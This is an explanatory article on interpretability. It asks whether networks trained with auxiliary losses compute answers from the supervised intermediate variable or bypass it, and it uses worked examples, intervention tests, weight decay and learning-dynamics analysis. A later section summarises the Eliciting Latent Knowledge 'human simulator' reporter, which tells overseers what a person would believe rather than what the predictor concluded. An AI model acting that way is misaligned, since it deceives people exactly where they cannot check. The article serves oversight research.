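# Do trained networks reuse supervised intermediate variables or compute in parallel?

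## Two ways to satisfy the same training loss, and how to tell them apart

Intermediate supervision trains a neural network to produce a specified partial result as well as the final answer. An arithmetic network might have to hold a running sum at a chosen point inside it. A language model answering a two-step question, such as which country a novel's author comes from, might have to hold the author's name. People who train networks this way usually hope that the answer will then come from the partial result, since that would let them inspect it and correct it when it is wrong. The training doesn't guarantee this, because the network can hold an accurate partial result in the assigned place and still work out its answer from something else.

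A neural network passes its input through a series of *layers*, and each layer produces a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*, and later layers take that total as input. A hidden state of 500 numbers is a point in a 500-dimensional space, and a quantity such as a sum can lie along one *direction* in that space, as height does in a room. A *linear probe* recovers the quantity with a weighted sum of the state's numbers.

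Researchers normally fit probes to a finished network, to find out what its states contain. They can also fit the probe during training and let its errors change the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe training on several tasks at once in these terms, as supervised probing that may alter the network's own parameters. The probe's error becomes an *auxiliary loss*, and training minimises the sum

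L = L_answer + λ·L_aux

where L_answer measures the error in the final answer, L_aux measures the error in the probe's reading of the intermediate quantity, and λ sets how much the auxiliary part counts. The intermediate quantity is the *supervised variable*. Current systems train on sums of this form. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) adds one linear read-out per quantity to a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) combines an answer loss with a weighted loss on reasoning steps, and has a small decoder network where the linear probe would be. That decoder exists only for training. The model later produces its answers without it.

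*Supervise What Decides Success* says explicitly that the auxiliary loss only requires the state to include the chosen quantities.

### Four networks, one loss

Suppose a network is trained to compute (a+b)·c from inputs a, b and c, and an auxiliary loss trains part of a middle layer to hold h = a+b. Even if training goes perfectly, at least four different networks could result.

The *reuse* network does what its designers hoped for and multiplies the supervised variable by c, so that y = h·c.

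The *parallel* network also represents h, because L_aux would be large otherwise. But it computes a + b a second time, stores this second copy, g, along a direction the probe does not read, and outputs y = g·c.

The *mixed* network blends the copies: y = (w·h + (1−w)·g)·c, for any weight w.

The *shortcut* network multiplies first and then adds, computing y = a·c + b·c without using the sum a+b. It still has an h, but doesn't use it to compute y.

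Given a = 2, b = 3, c = 2, each network returns 10 and its probe reads 5, so both parts of the loss are zero. They are also zero on every other input, so a larger dataset doesn't help. In the mixed network, changing w changes the answer at a rate of (h−g)·c, which is always zero because h and g are equal on every input. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights to lower the loss, therefore has no slope to follow along w. Distinguishing reuse from parallel computation requires a state in which h and g differ, and since no input produces one, someone has to create it by hand.

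So this loss can't determine which of the four the network learns. That must depend on the starting weights, the order in which the network learns things, or an added penalty such as weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights. Such influences are called *inductive bias*.

Small transformers do something similar to this shortcut. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a one-layer model to compute a² − b² modulo 113. The model could also have got the same answers by computing (a+b)·(a−b). Probes of the attention block recovered the squares almost perfectly but the sum and difference hardly at all, and interventions also indicated that the model was computing with the squares. a+b was not supervised in this model, but if it had been, the model could have represented a+b perfectly and still computed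 its answer from the squares.

### Four tests on one input

*Decoding* tests whether h is present by fitting a probe and checking whether it reads 5. *Removal* tests whether the answer needs h by setting h to zero and running the remaining layers. A *swap* runs the network on a donor input with a = 4 and b = 5, copies the donor's h = 9 into the original run, and changes nothing else. If the answer comes from h, it should change from 10 to 18. The *cut* tests whether h is enough by keeping h and c and setting every other route from a and b to zero.

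| Network | Probe reads | h set to 0 | h changed from 5 to 9 | Other routes cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse, y = h·c | 5 | 0 | 18 | 10 |
| Parallel, y = g·c | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Mixed, w = ½ | 5 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| Shortcut, y = a·c + b·c | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Researchers call this kind of swap an *interchange intervention*. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that adds three integers. If it adds the first two at some location and then adds the third, copying that location's contents from a run on 4, 5 and 6 into a run on 1, 2 and 3 should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The paper also constructs a network that would fail this test. One of its units holds the exact sum of the first two inputs, and a probe reads it without error, but the output weight on that unit is zero. The output comes from a different unit that adds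 all three inputs at once, so in the terms used here the network takes a shortcut and the partial sum is idle.

The parallel and shortcut rows of the table are identical. Both show a *bypass*, meaning that the answer barely changes when an experimenter corrupts the supervised state. A bypass therefore does not prove that the network holds a second copy of a+b elsewhere.

Using another probe to look for the second copy won't settle the question either. If a later state merely carries a and b separately, a probe with a weight of 1 on each can still read a+b, although the network never added them. The two networks can be told apart by what enters the multiplication. In the parallel network, a single quantity g enters it, and changing g from 5 to 9 gives 18. In the shortcut network, the products a·c and b·c travel separately, so copying only a·c from a donor with the same c gives 8 + 6 = 14.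 *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) sets up this kind of comparison for GPT-2 small, an early language model, adding three numbers. It states separate hypotheses for each pair the model might sum first, for summing all three at once, and for not having summed any yet.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives formal counterparts to removal and the cut. *Erasure* means that no information about a concept remains outside a chosen set of directions, and *encapsulation* means that those directions alone preserve all of it. A network can satisfy one without the other. In the parallel network, h alone encapsulates a+b perfectly, but erasure fails because information about a+b remains in g. Both properties describe where information is present, and the interventions test whether the answer depends on it.

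### Putting a number on reliance

The 14 in the mixed row suggests a measure. Define the *share of reliance* as

(answer after the swap − original answer) / (answer under full reuse − original answer)

For the mixed network, this ratio is (14 − 10)/(18 − 10) = 0.5. In general, the swap moves the network's answer by w·(9 − 5)·c, and full reuse would move it by (9 − 5)·c, so the ratio is w. The weight w can also be below 0 or above 1. A network with w = 2 moves its answer twice as far as full reuse would, and it has zero loss like all the others.

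The measure works when the network adds up its routes in fixed proportions and the full shift isn't zero (with c = 0 every network returns 0, whatever it reads). Without fixed proportions it can mislead badly, because the share can depend on whether the swap raises or lowers h. For example, suppose a network takes the smaller of its two copies, y = min(h, g)·c, with h = g = 5 and c = 2. Raising h to 9 leaves the answer at 10, so the share is 0. Lowering h to 1 reduces the answer to 2, exactly as under full reuse, so the share is 1. It is therefore sensible to swap in both directions, over many pairs of inputs, and to look at the spread of the shares as well as the average.

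When answers are words, the ratio can't be computed from the answers themselves, because there is no halfway point between two words. One can instead apply it to the scores a model gives to candidate answers, or count how often the answer changes to the donor's. For its two-step questions, *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) reports how often the answer changes to the donor's and how often it changes at all. Only a change to the donor's answer is evidence that the model used the value it received, since a change to an unrelated answer is damage.

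A better check also varies the next step. After the swap to h = 9, the reuse network returns 18 with c = 2 and 27 with c = 3, whereas an edit that only pushes the output towards "18" would give 18 both times. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran the equivalent check on language models they had trained to write down a running state after each move in a sequence. They altered the internal representation of one written state without changing the visible text. In cases where the edited and original values would lead to different next states, the model's next state followed the edited value 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, against about 2% for edits of the same rank in random directions. When they changed the upcoming move, the model's next state changed to match. This is about as clear as evidence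 of reuse gets, though the supervised state was a written token in the model's own text, which is an easier setting than an unmarked direction in a middle layer.

### How the tests go wrong

Decoding is the weakest of the four. It can succeed on quantities the network never uses, especially when the probe is expressive. In a second experiment by Lepori and colleagues, nonlinear probes reliably decoded a variable that was irrelevant to the task, while linear probes found no evidence of it. Low probe accuracy also doesn't prove that the network doesn't use a quantity. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied image models that count objects. States in the middle layers strongly influenced the count, although probes decoded the count poorly from those states. In the final layer, probes were accurate on the objects' states, but those states had no effect on the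 output.

Removing a variable can make it look essential even when the network doesn't use it. Many networks rescale each state to a standard length before passing it to the next layer. Suppose the middle state is (h, g, c) = (5, 5, 2), with length about 7.3, and an experimenter adds noise that raises h to 500. The length rises to about 500, so rescaling makes g and c about 68 times too small. The parallel network's answer then collapses, even though it doesn't use h. Real states have thousands of numbers, and modest edits hardly affect their length, but large edits are common. In two language tasks, Shih and colleagues found that edits 77 and 26 times the size of the natural change in the state changed the answer substantially, while edits of natural size had almost no effect.

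Setting h to zero can also make h look unused when the network relies on it. Suppose a network answers from h but switches to g whenever h is zero. Zeroing h leaves the answer at 10, but the swap changes it to 18, which shows that the network was using h. Trained language models do compensate in roughly this way, which is called self-repair. Correlated inputs cause a subtler problem. Guerner and colleagues give the example of an imaginary language in which one verb appears only in the plural and another only in the singular. Deleting exactly the right direction for grammatical number would still leave the number recoverable from the choice of verb. The same thing would happen in the arithmetic task if large values of c tended to accompany large sums. Drawing c independently of a and b avoids this.

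The swap is useful because it can create states that no input produces, such as h = 9 with g = 5, but training never determined what the network should do in those states. Geiger and colleagues, in their work on training with swaps, give the example of a small network that computes logical AND correctly on all four inputs. Swapping each of its two internal units between every ordered pair of inputs makes 32 swaps, and six give the wrong result because each unit carries a slight trace of the other input, enough to tip a borderline case. The network therefore scores 81.25% on the swap test even though its ordinary answers are all correct, and a small change to the weights removes the errors.

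A swap with no effect is harder still to interpret, because the experimenter may have swapped the wrong thing. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an edit to a model's written reasoning that strongly changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but the eventual answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no edit. The model may compute its eventual answer elsewhere, or the four-dimensional probe used in the analysis may have missed part of what the model uses. The paper doesn't test the second possibility.

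The cut is difficult in practice because someone has to find every other route. If they miss one, h looks sufficient when it isn't. If they accidentally cut c along with the rest, the reuse network also returns 0.

### Readable directions that the answer does not need

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, ran several of these tests on one system. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two hidden states, a slow "high-level" one and a fast "low-level" one. On Sudoku, linear probes on either state predicted whether the digit in a cell clashed with its row, column or box with 87 to 88% accuracy. The researchers then deleted the probe directions by subtracting the state's component along each one. Performance changed very little, about as much as when they deleted random directions. They conclude that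 the probe directions are not causally privileged.

Replacing the whole high-level state with one from a different Sudoku lowered the share of correct cells by more than 60 percentage points. So the network depended heavily on the state, but not on the directions in it that a person could read.

In the maze experiments, the removal test alone would have suggested that the low-level state hardly mattered. Setting that state to zero at any single step reduced the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 points, but replacing it with another maze's low-level state reduced it by 43 to 56 points from the fourth step on. A likely reason is that the network can refill an empty state from the input at the next update, whereas a plausible but wrong path causes errors.

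The Sudoku finding doesn't show that a supervised variable would also go unused, because nobody had trained this model to hold clash indicators. They are by-products that a probe can detect. Deleting one direction may also leave much of the quantity behind. When the researchers refitted their Sudoku probes from different random starts, the directions for the same target agreed only partly (an average cosine of about 0.71, where 1 is identical), although accuracy was nearly the same each time. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that many probes can reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions, and accuracy doesn't reveal which of these, if any, the model uses.

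*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows how a probe can miss a direction that the network uses. Along each of the main axes of variation in the states, an ordinary least-squares probe sets its weight to the covariance with the target divided by the variance along that axis. An irrelevant axis with variance 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10, while an axis the network relies on, with variance 4 and covariance 1, gets a weight of 0.25. The probe therefore points almost entirely along the irrelevant axis. A penalty on large weights in effect adds a constant to the divisor. With a constant of 0.1, the weights become about 0.01 and 0.24, and the probe turns towards the axis the network relies on.

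They tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model, by copying the value for one person's (the donor's) birth year into a run about another person. When they copied it along the least-squares probe's direction, the squared error between the model's predicted decade and the donor's decade stayed at 13.7, the same as with no edit. Copying along a penalised probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction optimised for the swap itself. Both probes read the same variable, so a model can use a variable even when editing along a probe's direction has no effect. The theory covers probes for continuous quantities, whereas the Sudoku probes classify, so it may not explain the Sudoku result. It is still reason enough to swap larger parts of the state before concluding that a variable is unused.

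### The two positions

People who expect reuse argue that the auxiliary loss has already forced the network to compute a+b and put it where later layers can reach it, so a second copy would take up extra weights and room in the state without adding anything to what h supplies. If training even slightly favours solutions that use less of either, whether through weight decay or some preference built into gradient descent, the duplicate should shrink and the network should come to compute the answer from h. On this view, a bypass needs a special explanation, such as a supervised state that is too noisy or comes too late to be useful, or an easier shortcut in the data. The edited language models of Shih and colleagues fit this view, because their next step computes from the supervised state.

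People who expect parallel computation argue that the training loss doesn't require the network to use h. L_aux is satisfied once h is readable, and L_answer is satisfied by any route that gets the answer right. Early in training h is still inaccurate, so the answer loss favors a separate route, and once that route works, no error remains to push the network off it. Large networks have enough spare capacity for a duplicate, and they often hold the same information in several places anyway. On this view, engineers have to enforce reuse. Geiger and colleagues did so by training networks directly on the outcomes of swaps, and in their experiments those networks followed the intended chain of computation more closely than networks trained with ordinary auxiliary tasks.

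## Which solution is cheaper: weight decay, complexity and noise

The case for reuse rests on the claim that training penalises a second copy of a+b. The size of the penalty depends on what is penalised, and it is easiest to calculate for weight decay, which favours the network with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the data equally well. The numbers in the next two parts are an example made up for this question, not a published result, but theorists have proved more general versions of the main step.

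### What a route costs

Suppose a signal passes through L weights in a row, each of which multiplies it. The strength of the route, a, is the product of the weights. For a fixed product, the sum of squares is smallest when all the weights are equal, so each weight is a^(1/L) and the whole chain costs

L·a^(2/L)

For example, three weights of 2 give a strength of 8 and a sum of squares of 12, whereas weights of 8, 1 and 1 give the same strength but a sum of squares of 66.

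Now replace one chain of strength 1 with two identical chains of strength ½. The output stays the same, but the cost may not:

| Weights in each chain | One chain of strength 1 | Two chains of strength ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | about 3.78 |

Halving a single weight quarters its square, so two half-strength routes together have half the weight-decay penalty of one full-strength route. In a chain of three weights, halving the chain's strength reduces each weight only to about 0.79 of its original value. Each half-strength chain therefore has 63% of the original penalty, and two of them have a larger total penalty than one full-strength chain.

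*Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (Zhang and Wang, 2022) proves this for networks made of many separate subnetworks of L layers, which each process the input and have their outputs added together. The units are ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. Weight decay on such a network is equivalent to a penalty on the subnetworks' strengths, each raised to the power 2/L. The deeper the subnetworks, the more strongly the penalty favours having few of them.

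The two-weight case has been known for longer. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) explains that weight decay on a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights amounts to a penalty on the product of their sizes. For the simplest two-layer linear network, *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) derives an exact equivalence with the lasso, a statistical method that penalises the absolute size of each coefficient and sets many of them to zero. This kind of penalty removes features the network doesn't need, but it gives no reason to merge duplicate neurons, because it is the same for one neuron of strength 1 as for two identical neurons of strength ½.

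### Reading h or computing it again

Return to the network with h = a+b. It has h already, so the only further cost of using h is the weight that reads it. Say that one weight is enough, and that a rival route from the inputs needs three. If a share s of the answer comes through h and the rest through the rival, the cost is

s² + 3(1−s)^(2/3)

The weight-decay penalty is 1 for full reuse (s = 1) and 3 for a full bypass (s = 0). At s = 0.9 it is about 1.46, because even a bypass with a strength of 0.1 needs three weights of about 0.46. The penalty falls all the way from s = 0 to s = 1, so training has no barrier to cross. The answer loss and the auxiliary loss are flat along this line, but weight decay adds a slope. It shrinks the bypass weights a little, which makes the answer slightly too small, and gradient descent makes up the shortfall partly by raising the weight on h. Over enough training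 steps, the bypass fades away.

The effect of weight decay on a competing path depends on the path's length. For a competing path of two weights, the penalty is s² + 2(1−s), where 1−s is the share of the answer that path carries. At s = 0.9 the penalty is 1.01, barely above the minimum of 1, so the path could keep carrying a tenth of the answer for a very long time.

The result changes if a second copy, g, already exists for some other reason. Another part of the task might need it, or it might have formed before h became accurate. Each copy then needs only one weight to read it, and the penalty is s² + (1−s)². This is lowest at s = ½, where it is 0.5, half the penalty for relying on either copy alone. So weight decay spreads reliance over copies that already exist, even though it discourages building a second one. A swap test on that network would give a share of reliance of 0.5.

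A small reading weight also adds very little to the weight-decay penalty, only 0.01 for a weight of 0.1. As long as a single weight can read h, the network with the lowest penalty in this model always takes at least some of its answer from h. If an experiment finds that the answer doesn't depend on the supervised state at all, something other than weight decay must be keeping the network at that solution, such as the order of learning or the form in which the state holds h.

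### Two outputs and one feature

In these sums the auxiliary loss provides h free of charge. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, worked out the joint cost when a network learns an auxiliary task and a main task together. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and two outputs, one per task. Each neuron responds to one direction in the input, its *feature*, and contributes to the auxiliary output with strength m_aux and to the main output with strength m_main. Among all networks that fit the data, the one with the smallest squared weights minimises

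Σ √(m_aux² + m_main²)

where the sum runs over the neurons. A neuron that serves both outputs with strength 1 costs √2, about 1.41. Two neurons with one output each cost 1 + 1 = 2. (The squared weights themselves come to twice these figures, 2.83 and 4.) Sharing is cheaper because one set of incoming weights does for both outputs.

When the auxiliary task already uses a feature with strength m_aux, using it for the main task with strength m_main adds √(m_aux² + m_main²) − m_aux to the weight-decay penalty. For m_main = 1, the added penalty is 1 for a new feature, 0.41 for a feature the auxiliary task uses with strength 1, and 0.16 for one it uses with strength 3. The more heavily the auxiliary task relies on a feature, the less penalty the main task adds by relying on it too.

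A stronger bias towards sharing always comes with a weaker bias towards *sparsity*, meaning reliance on a small number of features. This follows from what Lippl and Lindsey call a conservation law. If raising m_main by 1% increases the added penalty by p%, and raising m_aux by 1% changes it by q%, then p + q = 1 whatever the strengths (for small percentages). With a new feature, p is 1 and q is 0. The penalty is then proportional to strength, which favours using few features, but the auxiliary task has no influence. With a feature that the auxiliary task uses heavily, p approaches 2 and q approaches −1. The bias towards reuse is then at its strongest, but the penalty approaches proportionality to the square of the strength, which favours spreading the load across features, as it did with two existing copies of h.

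Between these extremes, in a regime they call *nested feature selection*, the network uses only a small subset of the auxiliary task's features. This regime covers a wide range of strengths when a network trains first on the auxiliary task and then on the main one, but a much narrower range when it trains on both together, as is usual with auxiliary losses. The theory therefore predicts that the answer will use features built by the auxiliary loss, but gives little reason to expect it to use only one. If several neurons carry a+b in slightly different ways, the answer may depend on them in different proportions than the probe does. Deleting the probe's direction might then do little harm, even though the two computations share most of their parts.

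The theory uses the smallest-weight solution as a stand-in for what gradient descent finds, which Lippl and Lindsey defend as a reasonable heuristic but don't claim as a theorem for deeper networks. Also, pressure to share work doesn't necessarily make a network compute the answer from the supervised state. The auxiliary and main outputs sit side by side, and neither takes the other as input. A neuron could compute a+b once and send it both to the supervised state and to a second place from which the answer is computed. This would count as sharing in Lippl and Lindsey's sense and would keep the weights small, but swapping the value at the supervised state would leave the answer unchanged.

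If the main task depends on a direction that is close but not identical to the auxiliary one, the jointly trained ReLU network uses separate neurons for the two directions.

### Cheap circuits and expensive ones

A well-known theory of how weight decay selects between solutions came from work on *grokking*, in which a small network gets every training example right but fails on new ones until it has trained for much longer. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that two mechanisms, or circuits, compete inside the network, one that memorises the training examples and forms quickly, and one that implements a general method and forms slowly. Both fit the training data, so weight decay determines which one wins out, favouring the more *efficient* circuit, the one that produces a given output score with smaller weights.

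They modelled each circuit as a chain of κ layers and found the same threshold as in the table above. If the circuits give identical outputs on the training data and κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit has any strength in the optimal solution. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, and the more efficient ones get more. Their own simulation used κ = 1.2 and a memorising circuit with twice the weight norm (the square root of the summed squares) of the general one. For these values, their formula makes the general circuit eight times as strong as the memorising one.

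The theory predicted a critical dataset size at which memorising and the general method need equally large weights, because memorising needs larger weights with every extra training example, while the general method does not. Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks that had already learned to add modulo 113 and training them further on a small subset of the examples. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining examples fell from perfect to near zero, and changing the strength of weight decay did not change that size. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended at middling accuracy, which suggests that those networks were running both circuits at once.

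Given weight decay and enough training, a network can move from the circuit it formed first to one with smaller weights. This is encouraging for reuse, because a network that starts with its own duplicate of a+b might later switch to h. That switch would be harder to detect than the one in the experiments, where the memorising circuit failed on new examples. The duplicate is right on every input, so switching to h would not change the network's accuracy.

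Later work has reduced the role of weight decay in this explanation. Varma and colleagues themselves called their reliance on it the biggest limitation, since grokking also happens without it, and suggested that gradient descent itself has some similar bias. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weight norm rose throughout training. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists comparable findings by two other groups, one on handwritten digits, and concludes that a falling norm isn't necessary for grokking.

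Other experiments do link grokking to smaller weights. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), networks of the same size began to generalise at a consistent weight norm. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) notes that this held for two activation functions, even though one took 6.9 times as long as the other to reach that norm, and that the experiment had only one run per configuration. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found a lower norm at generalisation than at memorisation in all 14 runs that had a real delay between the two.

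When a network's weight norm falls as it generalises, we can't tell from that alone which change caused the other. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises the possibility that finding the general solution lets the weights shrink. In its experiments, networks still generalised quickly and reliably when their weights were periodically rescaled to their original size, which the paper attributes to the size of each update relative to the weights. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) obtained grokking with penalties other than the sum of squared weights. These results are compatible with the general idea that training favours the solution with the smaller penalty. But the calculation with s describes only one of several pressures, and nobody can tell from the weight-decay setting how strongly a given network will favour that solution.

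### When a second computation pays

Everything so far assumes that h is exact. Suppose instead that h and g each carry a random error with variance σ², and that the two errors are independent. An answer that takes a share w from h and the rest from g has an error variance of

(w² + (1−w)²)·σ²

With w = ½, the variance is σ²/2, half that of either estimate alone. The variance varies with w in the same way as the weight-decay penalty for reading two existing copies, so reducing either one pushes the network towards an even blend.

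Noise can even make the copy worth building. Splitting the answer evenly between h and the three-weight copy gives a sum of squared weights of about 2.14, compared with 1 for full reuse. The split lowers the total loss if the extra 1.14, multiplied by the small constant μ that sets the strength of weight decay, is less than the σ²/2 reduction in squared error. If μ is 0.01, an error with a standard deviation σ of about 0.15 is enough, which is small compared with sums like 5 or 9.

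This argument depends on the two copies' errors being independent. If the errors each have variance σ² and correlation ρ, their average has variance (1+ρ)σ²/2. When both copies make the same error because they use the same blurred input, ρ is 1 and averaging doesn't reduce the variance. Averaging helps with errors that arise inside the network, separately in each copy. Dropout, a training method that randomly sets hidden units to zero, deliberately creates such errors. A small arithmetic network trained to near-perfect accuracy would have hardly any, so this reason for a second computation would no longer apply.

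The scale of h also matters. An auxiliary loss makes h readable by the probe, whose own weights can be large, so training may leave h at half its natural size. Reading h at full strength then takes a weight of 2, and the weight-decay penalty becomes 4s² + 3(1−s)^(2/3). The penalty is now 4 for full reuse (s = 1) and 3 for the full rival (s = 0). It is lowest, at about 2.72, for a blend that takes about 28% of its answer from h.

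The mismatch can be worse. The networks that Varma and colleagues studied add modulo 113 by turning each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies and combining these with trigonometric identities. Suppose an auxiliary loss had made a middle state hold a+b as a plain number between 0 and 224. To use it, later layers would need many ReLU units to turn it into rapidly oscillating waves. The representations of a and b already contain such waves, so starting again from those could well take fewer units.

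According to *PathProx* (2022), ordinary gradient descent with weight decay seldom reaches the sparse solutions that theory predicts, and the paper proposes a different training algorithm for reaching them. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) cites experiments in which networks did end up with few active neurons after many iterations, so longer training may help. Weight decay acts slowly. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, both ordinary values, a weight that has no effect on the output takes about 69,000 steps to halve. A duplicate that still contributes to correct answers shrinks more slowly, because the answer loss counteracts the decay.

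### Short programs and robust ones

*Simple versus Short*, an essay on singular learning theory, disputes the usual assumption that training favours short solutions, meaning those with the fewest working parts. Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Its measure of complexity, the *learning coefficient*, depends on how quickly a model's fit gets worse as its parameters move away from a solution. A parameter contributes ½ if the loss rises with the square of the change, but only ¼ if it rises with the fourth power. Given equally good fits and plenty of data, Bayesian inference favours the solution with the lower total.

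In the essay's example, each symbol of a computer program's code has some chance of being misread. If the program can recover from a misread symbol, its output changes more slowly as that chance grows from zero, and the symbol adds less to the learning coefficient. An error-correcting program can therefore get a higher probability than an equally long and accurate program that doesn't correct errors.

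The simplest way to correct errors is to run the same computation several times and take a majority vote. If each of three runs fails independently 1% of the time, the majority fails about 0.03% of the time. Redundant copies add parts to a network, but the network may still be simpler as measured by the learning coefficient. Training could therefore be more likely to produce a network with redundant copies of a+b.

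The argument does not yet establish that conclusion. The essay compares programs of equal length. A longer program could still have a lower total if each symbol contributed little enough, since sixteen symbols at ¼ each total 4 and ten at ½ each total 5. But the redundancy has to lower the contribution per symbol enough to offset the extra symbols. Two copies also can't correct an error by majority. In a network that averages h and g, an error of size δ in h moves the answer by δ/2, so the squared loss still rises with δ², though with a smaller coefficient. Removing the quadratic term takes at least three copies, or some way to detect which of two is wrong. Finally, the result is about Bayesian inference, and the essay says nobody knows whether neural network training has the same preference. It offers one candidate for evidence, the "backup heads" in transformers, which are components that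 take over when another one stops working.

### Translating a predictor or simulating a person

AI safety researchers have also debated which solution takes fewer resources, in a more ambitious setting. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. Its *predictor* forecasts what the security camera will show, and presumably works out where the diamond is in the process. Its *reporter* learns to answer questions about the scene from examples that people have labelled. The designers want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which looks up the predictor's own conclusion about the diamond. They might instead get a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. Both answer correctly on all the training examples, but their answers differ when a thief fools the camera.

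The translator corresponds to reuse. The simulator computes in parallel, but it computes a different quantity, which agrees with the fact wherever people could check. A duplicate of a+b is wasteful and makes the network harder to correct, whereas a human simulator gives wrong answers where people can't check, which is when the right ones matter most.

Both solutions fit the training examples equally well, so Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a penalty that would distinguish them, starting with complexity. A simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world, while a translator only needs a way to find each concept inside the predictor, which sounds simpler. Their counterexample is a very large predictor. The human model stays the same size however big the AI becomes, but translation gets harder as the predictor's concepts move away from ours. If the predictor represents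 a room as atoms or fields, finding "the number of people" in it could be more complex than imitating a person.

They thought a penalty on computation time was more promising. The simulator has to infer everything from the video, which takes a lot of computation. The translator can "re-use" inference the predictor has already done, and the saving might grow as AI systems do. This is the closest their report comes to arguing that a network will read h because h has already been computed. But the training questions may never require hard inference. If the human model can answer them with little computation, the simulator's computation time stays fixed while the translator's still grows with the predictor. Problems that do require a lot of computation, such as reading an encrypted message, might be too hard for both reporters and so favour neither. They considered this counterexample less damaging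 than the others and left open the possibility that some dataset would favour translation.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters for relying on quantities that the predictor computes late. What happens to the diamond comes before the video of it, so an honest reporter could stop reading early. The penalty fails if a thief rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal. Rigging the camera settles that people will believe the diamond is safe before it is settled whether it is, so the penalty favours a reporter that answers "safe" at that point.

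The calculation with h and the three-weight rival has the same structure, since it compares the weights needed to read a quantity with the weights needed to compute it again. Reuse won there because reading took one weight. An auxiliary loss on a linear probe keeps the quantity easy to read, but it requires people to supply correct values for the quantity during training. Christiano, Cotra and Xu were concerned with knowledge that people can't always check, where nothing keeps translation simple. Their counterexample of the huge predictor is therefore a weaker objection to reusing a supervised variable than to direct translation, although it applies again whenever the supervised form is hard for later layers to use, as with the plain number and the sines and cosines.

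The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another reporter, one that would avoid several of the suggested penalties. It reads the predictor's internal state but uses it only as a source of random numbers, to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video. This is simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state whenever simulating a person is. Scrambling that state would change the reporter's answers, even though they don't reflect what the predictor concluded about the diamond.

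## Which solution is learned first

Weight decay can take tens of thousands of steps to shrink a duplicate computation, and a network often answers correctly long before that. The order in which routes to the answer form may therefore matter more than how heavily weight decay penalizes each one. The same remaining error in the answer trains every route, so a route that eliminates this error also removes the signal the others would have learned from.

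### Two routes and one error

The model below is a made-up illustration, not a published result, though its equations are a special case of ones that Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, derived for a larger family of networks. The network's answer is

u·h + v²·p

where h is the supervised variable and p is a second copy of the same quantity (called g in the earlier examples). One weight, u, reads h. The route through p has two weights in a row, both equal to v, so its strength is v². A correct answer needs a total strength of 1, which leaves an error of r = 1 − u − v². When gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights grow at the rates

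du/dt = r and dv/dt = v·r

The extra factor of v in the second equation slows learning of the competing solution. Each weight's effect on the output is scaled by the other weight in the chain, so when both are tiny, the chain barely responds to the error at first. One unit of time is how long h would take on its own to reduce the error to 37% of its initial size.

Suppose u starts at 0, v starts at 0.01, and h is accurate from the beginning. Dividing one equation by the other gives v = 0.01·exp(u). Since u can't rise above 1, v can't grow beyond about 0.027, and the rival ends with a strength of 0.0007. The rival stops growing because there is no error left to drive learning, not because it is penalised.

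If h isn't ready, v grows alone and reaches half strength after about 4.6 time units. Suppose h becomes accurate at that moment. Only half the error is left, and v is now 0.71, so it grows almost as fast as u. Training ends with 0.22 of the answer coming through h and 0.78 through the rival. Other arrival times give other splits:

| h becomes accurate at time | Rival's strength by then | Final share through h | Final share through rival |
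|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 2.3 | 0.01 | 94% | 6% |
| 3.5 | 0.1 | 64% | 36% |
| 4.6 | 0.5 | 22% | 78% |
| 5.7 | 0.9 | 3% | 97% |

In every row, the trained network answers correctly and a probe decodes h correctly. A delay of 2.3 units at the start barely reduces the network's reliance on h, but a similar delay from 3.5 to 5.7 nearly eliminates it. Once the error is zero, the split between reusing h and computing in parallel stays fixed unless something else, such as weight decay, changes it.

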